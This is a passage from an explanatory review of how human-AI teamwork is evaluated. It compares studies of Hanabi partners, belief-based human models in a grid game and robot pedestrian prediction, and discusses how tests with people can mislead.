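Mayer and colleagues then tried to predict the choices. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect, but people preferred agents whose scores were close to their own. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that took targets they were already chasing. Measures of play predicted 62 percent of choices, compared with about half for guessing. Questionnaire answers predicted 81 to 84 percent, which is less surprising because people gave them shortly before choosing. Participants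 received 5 dollars for taking part, so choosing the weaker partner apparently cost them nothing.

The choice of partners in a study can also affect how closely scores and opinions agree. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), people's Hanabi partners included RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. A partner like this is likely to get both low scores and low ratings, so including it can make scores and opinions agree more than they would among serious candidates.

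People may have a good reason to prefer a lower-scoring assistant, such as wanting to contribute to the result. But an evaluator who reports only ratings could recommend an assistant that is pleasant and does little. The evaluator should name the main measure in advance and report the others beside it.

### A model of what people believe

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) compared human models, which neither Siu and colleagues nor Mayer and colleagues did. In the study's game, a person and an AI agent move at the same time on an 8-by-8 grid. Each has their own star and triangle, and they earn points only if both reach their stars or both reach their triangles without colliding. They can't communicate, so each has to guess the other's goal from their moves.

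Yu and colleagues trained an assistant by reinforcement learning with each of three human models:

- an optimal player, which amounts to self-play
- a behavior clone, which heads for its own goal regardless of what the AI seems to be doing
- a belief model, which infers the AI's goal from its moves using Bayes' rule and takes that into account

The belief model assumes that people expect the AI to move as the clone would. It therefore includes the clone and also represents a person who watches and adapts.

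In simulation, each assistant did better than the other when its partner was the model it had trained with. With the belief model as the partner, the belief-trained assistant earned an average reward of 0.77 and the clone-trained one 0.66. With the clone as the partner, they earned 0.58 and 0.63. Because simulation didn't establish which assistant was better, Yu and colleagues recruited 400 people, randomly gave each of them one of five assistants, and had them play 30 games. The belief-trained assistant earned the most. It earned significantly more than the clone-trained one, which in turn earned significantly more than the one trained by self-play (p < 0.0001 for both). The other two assistants had trained with varied populations of artificial partners, and one of these, trained by Fictitious Co-Play, did not differ significantly from the clone-trained assistant.

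Some of the games suggest how the belief-trained assistant helped. In one layout, it moved upward early to signal that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. The self-play assistant's first moves didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the matching shape.

The study measured joint performance for all three models, but it measured predictive fit less completely. When people had been told which goal to reach, the clone predicted 79.0 percent of new players' actions, compared with 44.6 percent for the optimal player. In the final games, where people chose their own goals, the clone predicted 61.2 percent of actions when given a random goal and 73.2 percent with belief inference added. In both comparisons, the better predictor led to the better assistant. However, the figures come from two different sets of games, and the last two are averages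 over people playing with all five assistants. A model's accuracy in predicting people who play with the assistant trained on it would be more informative.

An earlier test in a simpler grid complicates the result. In it, 200 people watched another player's moves and said which of two goals the player was heading for. The belief model's log loss on their answers was 0.75, which was better than the 0.93 of a version that assumed optimal players but worse than the 0.69 that an even guess would get, if the figures use natural logarithms. The belief-trained assistant still performed best with people in that grid too. Perhaps the model only had to identify which moves make the assistant's goal clearer, without accurately predicting how sure people would be.

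### Five ways to predict where people walk

Stratton and colleagues measured both prediction and joint performance for several human models, and found no such agreement. Two people carried blocks between tables to build towers in a space 3.5 meters square, while a robot drove from table to table. The robot used the same controller throughout but predicted people's movements in different ways. Each of the 80 people worked with all five versions. One version ignored people completely. The table gives the average distance between predicted and actual positions over the next 4.8 seconds for the other four:

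| Prediction method | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| People keep their current speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network trained on pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Planner that assumes people cooperate | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

At both sites, trials with smaller prediction errors had lower team productivity, measured by how often the people and the robot reached their goals (p < 0.001). Prediction error was not significantly related to people's ratings of workload or discomfort.

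When people walk faster, they finish more towers and also end up farther from where the robot expected. Productivity and prediction error can therefore rise together whatever model the robot uses, so this result doesn't show that better predictions slow a team down.

Comparing the versions of the robot directly avoids this problem. Team productivity was higher with the version that ignored people than with the neural-network or cooperative-planner versions, partly because the robot itself drove efficiently. But people found it more uncomfortable than the neural-network version. At both sites, the neural network predicted slightly worse than assuming that people keep a constant speed and direction. People still moved more smoothly around the robot that used it, so lower prediction error was evidently a poor guide to which robot to choose.

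Stratton and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, predictions with the same average error can differ in ways that matter to the robot. If it underestimates someone's speed, for example, it may think it has time to cross in front of them and end up blocking their path. Second, people did less to avoid collisions than the robot did. In Michigan, where the robot weighed about 25 kilograms, they tended on average to move slightly toward a collision. In Toulouse, where it weighed 227 kilograms, they made a little more room, and the cooperative planner predicted them much better. The sites differed in other ways too, so the robot's size may not be the cause.

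The comparison is limited because the robot never drove faster than 0.3 meters per second, which may have left little for good predictions to improve. Its controller also updated 50 times per second with the simplest methods but only 8 with the cooperative planner, so the versions differed in more than their predictions.

*From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) compared a neural network with the simple assumption that people keep walking at the same speed and in the same direction. When people walked normally, the network's average error was 0.26 meters, compared with 0.39 for the simple assumption, but the robot's safety and travel time were indistinguishable. The network's advantage comes partly from the scoring, which appears to use the closest of 20 predictions. With one prediction, its error was 0.36 meters, and it did worse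 than the simple assumption in two other conditions, where people walked straight ahead regardless of the robot or suddenly turned back. The study ran only 10 or 20 trials per method in each condition, so a difference had to be about 0.9 to 1.25 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Finding no difference in safety or travel time is therefore weak evidence that prediction didn't matter.

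### How tests with people mislead

Volunteers don't always try to do the task. Carroll and colleagues suspected that some of their volunteers were testing the AI's limits. Paying for results discourages this. Yu and colleagues, for example, paid 5 cents for every game in which both players reached the same shape. But bonuses also hide what people do when they are bored or annoyed. An evaluator who expects users to test an assistant's limits could ask a separate group to do so and report that group's results separately.

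Short sessions favor assistants that are easy to work with immediately. Suppose people score 100 in every game with one assistant, while with another they start at 80 and gain 5 points per game until they reach 120. Over five games, people average 90 with the second assistant, so it looks worse, but over 20 games they average 111. Stratton and colleagues' trials lasted about three and a half minutes each, and Mayer and colleagues' whole experiment took 25 minutes. Longer sessions aren't always practical because people get tired. Stratton and colleagues found in pilot tests that people could manage at most five versions of the robot. Inviting some participants back another day would show whether the ranking lasts.

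The participants' experience can also change the result. Siu and colleagues' ten novices rated the two Hanabi partners about equally, while the 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower. A study with only novices would have missed the problem. It would also have left out experts, whose opinions may matter first because Siu and colleagues expect them to be among the earliest users of such systems at work.

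Finally, researchers usually decide what counts as success and tell everyone, which makes the return easy to calculate. As with tests of goal inference, the findings may not carry over to goals people choose for themselves. To check this, an evaluator could let participants choose what to build, have them write it down where the assistant can't see it, and ask them at the end how close the finished build came to that goal and whether they had changed their minds.
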